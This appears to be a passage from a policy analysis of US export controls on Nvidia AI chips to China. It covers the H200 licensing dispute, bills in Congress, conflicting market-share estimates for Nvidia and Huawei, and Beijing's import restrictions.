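The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reached a similar result (CNAS 2026). It put the cap at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the number it said Chinese factories were expected to make.

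If the million H200s took no sales from Huawei or other Chinese chipmakers, China would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H200s. If they replaced every Chinese chip, it would still have one million, compared with the equivalent of 400,000 if Nvidia sold nothing. So on McGuire's estimates, sales on this scale would increase China's computing power even if they badly hurt Huawei. The defenders' first argument holds even if Nvidia's chips replace some Chinese ones, but their claim that sales would do little to hold Huawei back does not.

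Both depend on the production estimates. If Chinese factories could make several times as many chips as estimated, the H200s would add proportionately less to China's supply and would be more likely to compete with Huawei for customers.

Even if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's absence could let it charge more and spend the extra money on developing better chips. Defenders of the restrictions answer that money cannot quickly buy Huawei the foreign machines and memory it lacks. That argument weakens if Chinese companies learn to make them.

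The H200's poor sales are also a problem for defenders of the restrictions, since companies desperate for chips should have rushed to buy it. McGuire cites January reports that Chinese companies had already ordered two million, so lack of interest probably isn't the whole explanation. But if Beijing won't let those companies take delivery, allowing H200 exports adds much less to China's computing power than McGuire feared.

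AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would approve only chips that perform about as well as China's latest widely available ones. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, and Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit from each American advance. But if China is short of chips of every kind, weaker Nvidia chips would still add to its supply, so the compromise would also need a limit on the number sold. AI Frontiers considers the current limit too generous.

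Sales to China might also leave fewer chips for American customers, because the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips need much of the same memory and factory capacity. The January rule requires exporters to certify that this won't happen, though McGuire doubts the Commerce Department could prove a certificate false. Huang agrees with part of the concern, and said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A two-to-one lead would satisfy that principle, but defenders of the controls want a much bigger one.

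### Military use and rival models

Members of Congress tend to talk about the military first. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia of wanting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said "We must starve China of the compute they need to compete", and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said Americans did not want their AI to contribute to China's "relentless military expansion". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg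 Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies, including Tencent, that it says have links to the Chinese military. In November 2026 a House committee said the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list. This shows that being on the list did not rule a company out, though an approval does not mean that a chip arrived.

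China's military can get around the licence condition against military use by using a model that a civilian company trained on licensed chips. Anthropic says the military already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, which the military can download.

The military argument justifies stopping civilian sales only if the extra chips would give China's armed forces something they could not get otherwise. Huang says China already has enough chips for national security. But the armed forces can also use civilian models, and reserving chips for the military would not by itself improve those models. The military argument therefore depends largely on the argument about total computing power, which is that the more chips Chinese companies have, the better the models available to the armed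 forces.

The same chips could strengthen the competitors of American AI companies. McGuire imagines Nvidia selling three million H200s in a year, split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would have 750,000, while the largest data centre operating when he wrote, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had the equivalent of about 275,000. With that many chips, Chinese labs could close the gap with American models much faster.

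Huang replies that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology, including American chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping the restrictions, because it competes with the Chinese labs that would use those chips. It also argues on safety grounds that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

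### The bills in Congress

McGuire thinks the simplest and best policy would be to refuse all exports of AI chips to China. Congress is considering milder measures. In early December 2026, its leaders planned to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, 11 days after Trump announced the H200 decision. It would give Congress a say over chip exports like the one it has over foreign arms sales. The first version covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The committee still approved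 it 42 to 2 in January, after adding a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it but had also introduced a stricter bill that would ban H200 sales, Roll Call (2026) reported.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the current package of three bills. The Blackwell ban would now last at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines.

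| | Current policy | With the three bills |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | Officials normally refuse a licence, but the administration can change this policy | A ban in law for at least 18 months |
| H200 | Officials decide case by case | Officials still decide, but Congress has 30 days to block a licence |
| Chips already abroad | Exporters describe the buyer's security before the sale | The Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory checks |
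| Chipmaking machines | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each set their own controls | Allies have 150 days to align their rules; companies such as ASML need US permission to service restricted machines in China |

The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power over the internet from advanced chips in data centres abroad.

The biggest change would be putting some of the limits into law. CNAS calls the January rule a statement of current policy, because the administration can revise it or approve more powerful chips at any time. The bills would stop the administration from approving Blackwell sales to China, at least temporarily, but the H200 could still go there. In the version that Mast introduced, Congress could stop a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds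 vote in both chambers.

The MATCH Act matters most for Huawei, because it is the only one of the three aimed at the machines that Huawei's suppliers need.

The plan to attach all three bills dates from July 2026, when the Chinese government denounced it as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In the United States, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a defence bill without the chip measures, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this would avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

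Nvidia's position has become less clear. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, an earlier proposal to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, reminded Huang of this and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Scott's support was the last approval needed to add the bills to the defence package. He first backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In a survey published the same day by the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass the bills without delay.

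## Who holds China's AI chip market

Nvidia shipped more AI chips in China than any other company in the first half of 2026, according to the most detailed public count of the market, although Huang and the defenders of the restrictions agree that it has lost its business there. The count comes from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters saw in October. The fullest account of it is 劉 (2026), *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

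### The IDC count

IDC put total shipments at 2.008 million accelerators. Of these, 991,000 were graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes, and 1.016 million were other designs, including Huawei's Ascend. The two figures add up to 1,000 less than the total because of rounding.

A reporter for the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily also saw the data. The resulting article, 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), says that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, shipped 133,000, and that Cambricon, Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip unit), Hygon and Moore Threads each shipped between 50,000 and 100,000. The table below recalculates the shares from IDC's total. Where IDC's exact figure is not public, the table shows the range that fits both the rounded share and the newspaper's limits.

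| Maker | Units, first half of 2026 | Share reported | Share recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | 33.8% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | 28.5% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 7% | 6.6% |
| Cambricon | 90,000–100,000 | 5% | 4.5–5.0% |
| Kunlunxin | 70,000–90,000 | 4% | 3.5–4.5% |
| Hygon | 50,000–70,000 | 3% | 2.5–3.5% |
| All others | about 380,000 | not reported | about 19% |

According to 劉's article, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together made 95% of the accelerators that were not GPUs, but the table's units for those four companies add up to at most 895,000, which is 88% of 1.016 million. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order of the top two.

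IDC's growth rates make it possible to work out the figures for the first half of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, all GPU shipments fell by 26%, and shipments of other accelerators rose by nearly 80%:

- Nvidia: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million
- All GPUs: 991,000 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.34 million
- Other accelerators: 1,016,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.56 million

The whole market was therefore about 1.9 million units, and Nvidia had roughly 64% of it. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped "more than 300,000". The Chinese reports use a phrase that means between 300,000 and 400,000, or 16% to 21% of the market.

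Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of roughly 4 million cards in 2025, or 55%, and Huawei about 812,000, or 20%, according to IDC figures reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves about 1 million Nvidia cards out of 2.1 million in the second half. If both IDC reports count the same products, Nvidia's share fell from 64% in the first half of 2025 to about 47% in the second half and 34% in the first half of 2026.

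IDC expected total shipments to grow by 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%. GPU shipments fell by 26% in the first half, so to meet that forecast they would have to be higher in the second half than a year before. Nvidia announced in November that it would stop shipping H200s, which makes that less likely.

### Estimates that disagree

Other analysts think Huawei is already ahead. The brokerage firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and predicted 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News. In the same article, Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said that Huawei now "leads domestically". In September, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken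 Nvidia's in the data Huawei could collect, 东方财富网 reported.

*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, forecasts that Chinese chipmakers as a group will take nearly 90% of China's "high-end" market in 2026. Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

| Source | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | What the figure measures |
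|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, in May 2025 | early 2021 | 95% | not given | not stated |
| Huang, in May 2025 | spring 2025 | 50% | not given | not stated |
| Huang, in October 2025 | autumn 2025 | 0% | not given | not stated |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% | accelerator cards shipped |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | share of the AI chip market, unit of measurement not stated |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | accelerators shipped for data centres |
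| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% | as for 2025 |
| TrendForce, forecast | 2026 | little more than 10% for all foreign makers | part of nearly 90% for all Chinese makers | "high-end" AI chips |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast | 2026 | not given | part of 45% for all Chinese makers | self-sufficiency rate |

Bernstein and IDC can't be measuring the same thing. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% from about 4 million, which would make the 2026 market about 4.8 million units. Bernstein's 8% for Nvidia would be about 380,000 units, but Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by the end of June, so it would finish the year with at least 14%. To reach 50%, Huawei would need about 2.4 million units, which means shipping more than three times as many in the second half as in the first.

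The TrendForce figure suggests an explanation. If Nvidia and AMD together have little more than a tenth of the high-end market, but Nvidia alone has a third of all units, then many of the Nvidia chips IDC counted must be weaker ones. Bernstein may also have left those out, or given them less weight by counting revenue instead of units.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of 45% self-sufficiency is harder to reconcile with the others. In IDC's count, companies other than Nvidia had 66% of the market in the first half of 2026. AMD sold some of that, so the Chinese share was lower. Morgan Stanley may be comparing Chinese production with everything buyers want, including unfilled orders, rather than with what they received.

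Huang's own figures are also hard to check, because he gave no unit of measurement. His 50% for spring 2025 is lower than the 64% derived from IDC data for the first half of 2025. Timing might explain the gap, as the H20 needed a licence from April and Nvidia's share was probably higher before then. His 0% for October 2025 is much further from IDC's data, in which Nvidia shipped about a million cards in the second half of that year.

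### How Nvidia can lead without data-centre revenue

Nvidia's forecasts seem to support Huang's figure of zero. In May, August and November 2026, the company assumed no "Data Center compute revenue from China". The November forecast was for $130 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) also reports that Nvidia assumed no data-centre chip sales to China in that forecast.

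Nvidia may still sell chips in China when its forecast assumes no sales there. Its May forecast also assumed none, but it shipped some H200s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in late July. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that these were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89 billion, so less than $890 million.

Even $890 million is far too little to explain IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia units. If it had paid for all of them, each would have cost about $1,300, a small fraction of the price of a data-centre chip. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, it would buy fewer than 36,000 H200s, or about 5% of IDC's count. The quarter also ran into July, so some of those H200s may have arrived after IDC's period ended.

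IDC has not explained what the other units were. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% market share by product or say whether it included the B200 and B300, two Blackwell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

Gaming and workstation cards probably account for many of them. These cards also use GPUs, so a company can put several in a server and run AI models on them, though they generally have less memory than data-centre chips and slower links. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* describes a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million such cards in a year, all compliant with the export rules, to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. That is about 500,000 every six months, which would be nearly three-quarters of Nvidia's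 678,000 if IDC counted them all.

Those sales would not appear in the revenue that Nvidia leaves out of its forecasts, because Nvidia reports PCs and workstations under Edge Computing, a category separate from Data Center. Worldwide Edge Computing revenue was $6.4 billion in the quarter to April 2026, up 29% from a year earlier, and $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. Heavy buying by Chinese AI companies could have caused that growth, but so could buying by gamers and businesses in other countries.

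Nvidia and IDC also measure sales in China differently. In its annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters and warns that the chips may go elsewhere. IDC counts shipments in China. If a Taiwanese company bought cards, built them into servers and sold the servers in Shanghai, Nvidia would record the revenue under Taiwan, while IDC should count the cards in China. If a Chinese company bought cards for a data centre in Singapore, Nvidia would record the revenue under China, and IDC should leave the cards out.

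The timing can also differ. A Reuters article, republished by Khaleej Times as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), described IDC's 2025 data as covering the "AI accelerator server market". If IDC counts a card when the finished server ships, its 2026 figures could include H20s that Chinese companies bought earlier and kept in stock. The figures could also include smuggled chips, since analysts who get their data from server makers may not know how each card entered China. Neither can be ruled out, but of these explanations, only gaming and workstation cards have a reported volume large enough to account for most of the gap.

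Much the same applies to October 2025, when Huang put Nvidia's share at zero. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences it received that August. China had already fallen to a low single-digit percentage of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to Asianet Newsable. For data-centre chips, therefore, zero was only a slight exaggeration. But Nvidia still had a large business with Chinese customers overall:

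| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | Share of its total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures include all products, and the last year includes H20s sold before the April 2025 licence requirement. Revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21% that year, but China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved, mostly because sales elsewhere grew so fast.

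### Who leads depends on the measure

IDC counts an H200 as one unit, the same as a gaming card (if it counts gaming cards at all), even though an H200 costs many times as much and does far more work. Unit share can therefore differ widely from revenue share, even among the smaller Chinese companies. TrendForce reports that Cambricon earned 5.99 billion yuan from data-centre chips in the first half of 2026. *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Global Times, 2026) puts Moore Threads' total revenue for the same period at 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million). Cambricon earned about three and a half times as much as Moore Threads, though it shipped at most twice as many units.

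Cambricon earned about 60,000 to 67,000 yuan ($9,000 to $10,000) per unit, based on shipments of 90,000 to 100,000 units. Huawei doesn't publish comparable revenue for Ascend. If its chips sold for about as much as Cambricon's, 572,000 of them would have brought in $5 billion to $6 billion. Even at half that price, Huawei would have earned about three times Nvidia's maximum possible revenue from H200s in China in the quarter to July. Nvidia had no revenue from data-centre chips there in the previous quarter. Huawei was therefore far ahead in revenue from data-centre chips sold legally in China.

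Counting gaming and workstation cards could bring Nvidia's revenue much closer to Huawei's. To match Huawei's $5 billion to $6 billion, Nvidia's 678,000 units would have to sell for an average of $7,500 to $9,000. The best workstation cards can cost that much, but most gaming cards are much cheaper. If IDC's figure consists mainly of gaming cards, Huawei probably leads by revenue even under IDC's broad definition of the market. A large number of smuggled Blackwell chips could reverse that, though Nvidia might not receive the high prices smugglers charge.

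Nvidia's position looks strongest when all its products are counted. Customers based in China accounted for about $4.6 billion, or 5.6%, of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Two such quarters would bring in about $9 billion, more than the estimate for Huawei's Ascend chips. But that revenue includes gaming cards, chips for cars, and equipment that Chinese companies use abroad, so it is a poor guide to who supplies China's AI data centres.

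Market share also differs from the share of chips in use, because accelerators can run for years and most of those Nvidia sold in 2025 are still working. IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to 6 million units shipped, of which Nvidia supplied about 2.9 million (48%) and Huawei 1.4 million (23%). Including earlier years would probably raise Nvidia's share. Chinese developers may therefore keep using CUDA for some time after their employers stop buying Nvidia's newest chips, which should slow the move to Huawei's software that Huang fears.

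### What Nvidia lost, and who gained it

If Nvidia once held roughly 95% of the market, as Huang says, then every estimate for 2025 and 2026 shows that it has lost a near-monopoly. Even IDC's estimate, the most favourable to Nvidia, puts its share at about a third.

Whether Nvidia has also lost the lead depends on which products are counted. It very probably has in chips for AI data centres, judging by its own accounts and estimates from Bernstein and TrendForce. Huang presumably meant this market, since Nvidia earns most of its money there. Across all product types, Nvidia was still 106,000 units ahead of Huawei at the end of June 2026, a month after Huang told CNBC that it had "largely conceded" the market. Nvidia also made 68% of the GPUs in IDC's count.

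The figures give less support to the idea that the market passed to Huawei alone. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 units, while its competitors' combined shipments rose by about 640,000. Huawei accounted for 170,000 to 270,000 of that increase, which is less than half. Much of the rest came from smaller Chinese companies, eight of which shipped more than they had a year earlier. Two of the larger ones are Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, whose parent companies might otherwise have bought more from Nvidia.

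Bernstein's figures are much more favourable to Huawei, but they show a similar pattern. From 2025 to 2026, Nvidia loses 32 percentage points of the market and Huawei gains only 10, leaving 22 for other companies. Huang's remark to CNA that "Chinese companies" had filled the vacuum is therefore more accurate than the headlines that named only Huawei.

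## Whether Washington or Beijing kept Nvidia out

Both governments kept Nvidia's AI chips out of China, mostly at different times. Washington began restricting them in 2022 and cut off the H20 in April 2025. Beijing became the main obstacle that August, just as Washington began to license the H20 again, and Beijing was still holding back the H200 when Huang gave his interviews in May 2026. In September 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson blamed both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports", according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

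| Nvidia chip | Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | from autumn 2022 | Normally refused licences | No known ban |
| A800, H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | Allowed sales | No known ban |
| H20 | early 2024 to April 2025 | Allowed sales | Informally discouraged purchases, which continued |
| H20 | April to July 2025 | Required a licence and granted none | No known ban |
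| H20 | from August 2025 | Granted licences for 15% of revenue | Told companies to avoid it |
| RTX Pro 6000D | from September 2025 | Required no licence | Told large companies to stop buying it |
| H200 | December 2025 to June 2026 | Agreed to sales for a 25% fee, then granted licences | Let in almost none |
| H200 | July to November 2026 | Continued to license it | Let in small quantities |
| B200 | since its launch | Banned sales | Has not had to decide |

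BIS publishes its rules, with reasons and numerical limits. Chinese officials often instruct companies in meetings or by telephone, so the public learns of those instructions from reporters' unnamed sources. Many of the Chinese dates in the table below are therefore the dates of news reports, and an instruction may have gone out days or weeks earlier.

### Washington's limits, 2022 to early 2025

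For the years up to spring 2025, Huang is largely right to blame Washington. Chinese companies were buying the A100, and later the A800 and H800, when BIS restricted them. They also bought what Nvidia was still allowed to sell, and its revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025, when the H20 was its main data-centre chip for that market.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were already advising companies to choose domestic chips over the H20. They stopped short of a ban because they did not want to handicap China's own AI companies, and sales continued.

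Washington then stopped those sales itself in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20. Chinese chipmakers used the next three months to release chips for inference, the H20's main use, according to *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Some added memory to hold larger models, while others focused on compatibility or lower power use.

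### The H20 dispute of 2025

In mid-July 2025 Huang announced in Beijing that the H20 could return to China, and predicted that it would do very well there. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese companies were rushing to place orders, and that most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best option for inference on performance and cost.

The Chinese government did not object at first. Asked about the H20 on 15 July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian declined to comment on individual companies and repeated that China opposed the "politicization, instrumentalization, and weaponization" of technology and trade. The next day, a state-backed trade council that had met Huang reposted a commentary praising his visit.

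Sixteen days after Lin's remarks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risk that the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to access or control the chip, and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. It also said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator has published no evidence of one.

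On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, and had asked some of them why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. Production of the H20 then paused, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). Nvidia's new licences brought in very little revenue.

On 17 September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to stay within the US limits, so it needed no American licence. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. This is the clearest case of Beijing acting alone, because Washington had not restricted the chip.

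In early November, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to zero and that "whatever policy we implemented" had made America lose it, according to PC Gamer. By then, Washington was licensing Nvidia's H20 chip and Beijing was telling companies not to buy it. American policy had caused much of the earlier decline and still kept out Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing caused the final drop to zero.

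### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials have cited security as a reason for caution about both the H20 and the H200. Their concern about tracking is more than a pretext, since Congress is considering location tracking for chips in the Chip Security Act. A government could reasonably keep chips that report their location out of its ministries and power grid.

But security alone doesn't explain which purchases Beijing has allowed. In July 2026 it planned to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy H200s to develop their models. If officials seriously believed Washington could switch the chips off, they would be unlikely to want the country's leading AI companies to use them for some of their most important work.

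Beijing also distrusts a supplier that Washington can cut off. By April 2025 Chinese companies had lost access to Nvidia chips three times. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that some of China's leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators discouraged H20 purchases partly in response. Geopolitechs found similar anger among Chinese readers, one of whom wrote that Washington was allowing the H20 "to stop Huawei from winning".

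Lutnick had bluntly stated Huang's own argument for selling to China, and that argument gives Chinese officials a good reason to refuse the chips.

Beijing also has a policy of buying domestic chips. Chinese officials worried that large imports of American processors would hold back the chip industry they had long wanted to build, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Telling Alibaba not to buy from Nvidia sends some of its money to Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker, just as Huang says the American bans do.

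The Chinese government says little about this in public. Asked about the H200 in July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, said that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it wanted "mutual benefit and win-win outcomes". The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission did not answer Reuters' questions in November about why H200s were not getting into China.

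### The H200 from December 2025

An H200 can legally enter mainland China only with a US export license from BIS and import clearance from Chinese officials. Trump's December 2025 announcement dealt only with US approval.

In mid-January 2026, around the time BIS published its new rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been telling shipping agents that the H200 was not allowed into China. Officials had also told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing reportedly approved a first batch later that month. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that month that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

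That was the position when Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "evacuated" the market, though he acknowledged Beijing's role more clearly on Bloomberg Television.

Beijing relaxed its restrictions a little in July. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, and that the total might be less than 200,000. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). Analysts quoted there expected the H200s to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Beijing wanted companies to put Chinese chips first for inference.

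Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that H200 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong had been "minimal", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

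Beijing was deciding on imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. A company that received 10,000 therefore got perhaps a tenth of what Washington allowed.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped. Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits are an obvious possible reason. But Nvidia announced the halt five days after Huang resigned, while its China business was under intense scrutiny in Washington, so political pressure at home may also have contributed.

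### What the licence records show

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish normally confidential licensing information. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figures as 3,444,160 and 879,868. The approvals cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026.

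EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, while Baidu could buy 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi could each buy 75,000 from AMD. The video company Kuaishou also had approval for 75,000.

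The records are dated 11 May, a few days before Huang travelled to Beijing. They show that Washington had approved large sales of Nvidia chips to China by the time of his interviews. The approvals alone come to more than twice the 400,000 H200-equivalents that McGuire's figures imply China could make in 2026.

The records also show that Washington had only partly opened the market. BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. In December 2025 Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, but by May it had approval for only 75,000. That number appears so often in the records that BIS was probably applying it as a limit to each buyer. The other 2.6 million chips requested had not necessarily been refused, since those applications may still have been waiting for a decision. The applications also do not measure demand exactly, because an exporter can request more chips than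 its customer ends up buying.

The records list the licensed sales as "Approved, not shipped", but they stop six months before Mast released them, so they can't show how many chips reached China. They also don't show why the chips had not shipped. Beijing's refusal is one explanation, but the newest licences may have been too recent for Nvidia or AMD to make the chips, send them through the required American laboratory test and deliver them.

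### The chips in Hong Kong

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, waiting to enter the mainland. AsiaOne published the Reuters article, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

If Washington licensed the exports and Beijing blocked the imports, such a stockpile would be expected in Hong Kong. American export rules treat the city as part of China, so an H200 needs the same licence to go there as to go to Shanghai. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, so a chip can arrive there without the clearance it needs to enter the mainland. Companies can't easily use so many chips in Hong Kong because the city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

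The number itself is hard to believe. Since Kessler said in mid-July that very few H200s had reached either Hong Kong or the mainland, nearly all 600,000 would have had to arrive in less than four months. Nvidia's revenue looks far too small for that. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October and less than $890 million in the quarter before:

- Total licensed sales: less than $3.29 billion
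- Spread over 600,000 chips: less than $5,500 each
- Chips that the total would buy at an assumed $25,000 each: fewer than 132,000

Another difficulty is that AMD accounts for at least 225,000 of the chips approved in the licence records, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Nvidia would have had to ship more than 90% of those to build the stockpile, unless it also used licences granted after 11 May. BIS did approve more buyers later, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

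Several things could explain why the figures differ. Nvidia may not yet have recorded revenue for chips that customers had not accepted, or it may have sold some to server makers outside China and not counted them as sales to China. The stockpile might also include chips that traders brought in without a licence. Reuters' sources may have been wrong about the stockpile's size. Nvidia's revenue is the safer guide to what it sold, and it suggests a stockpile of about 100,000 chips, if there is one.

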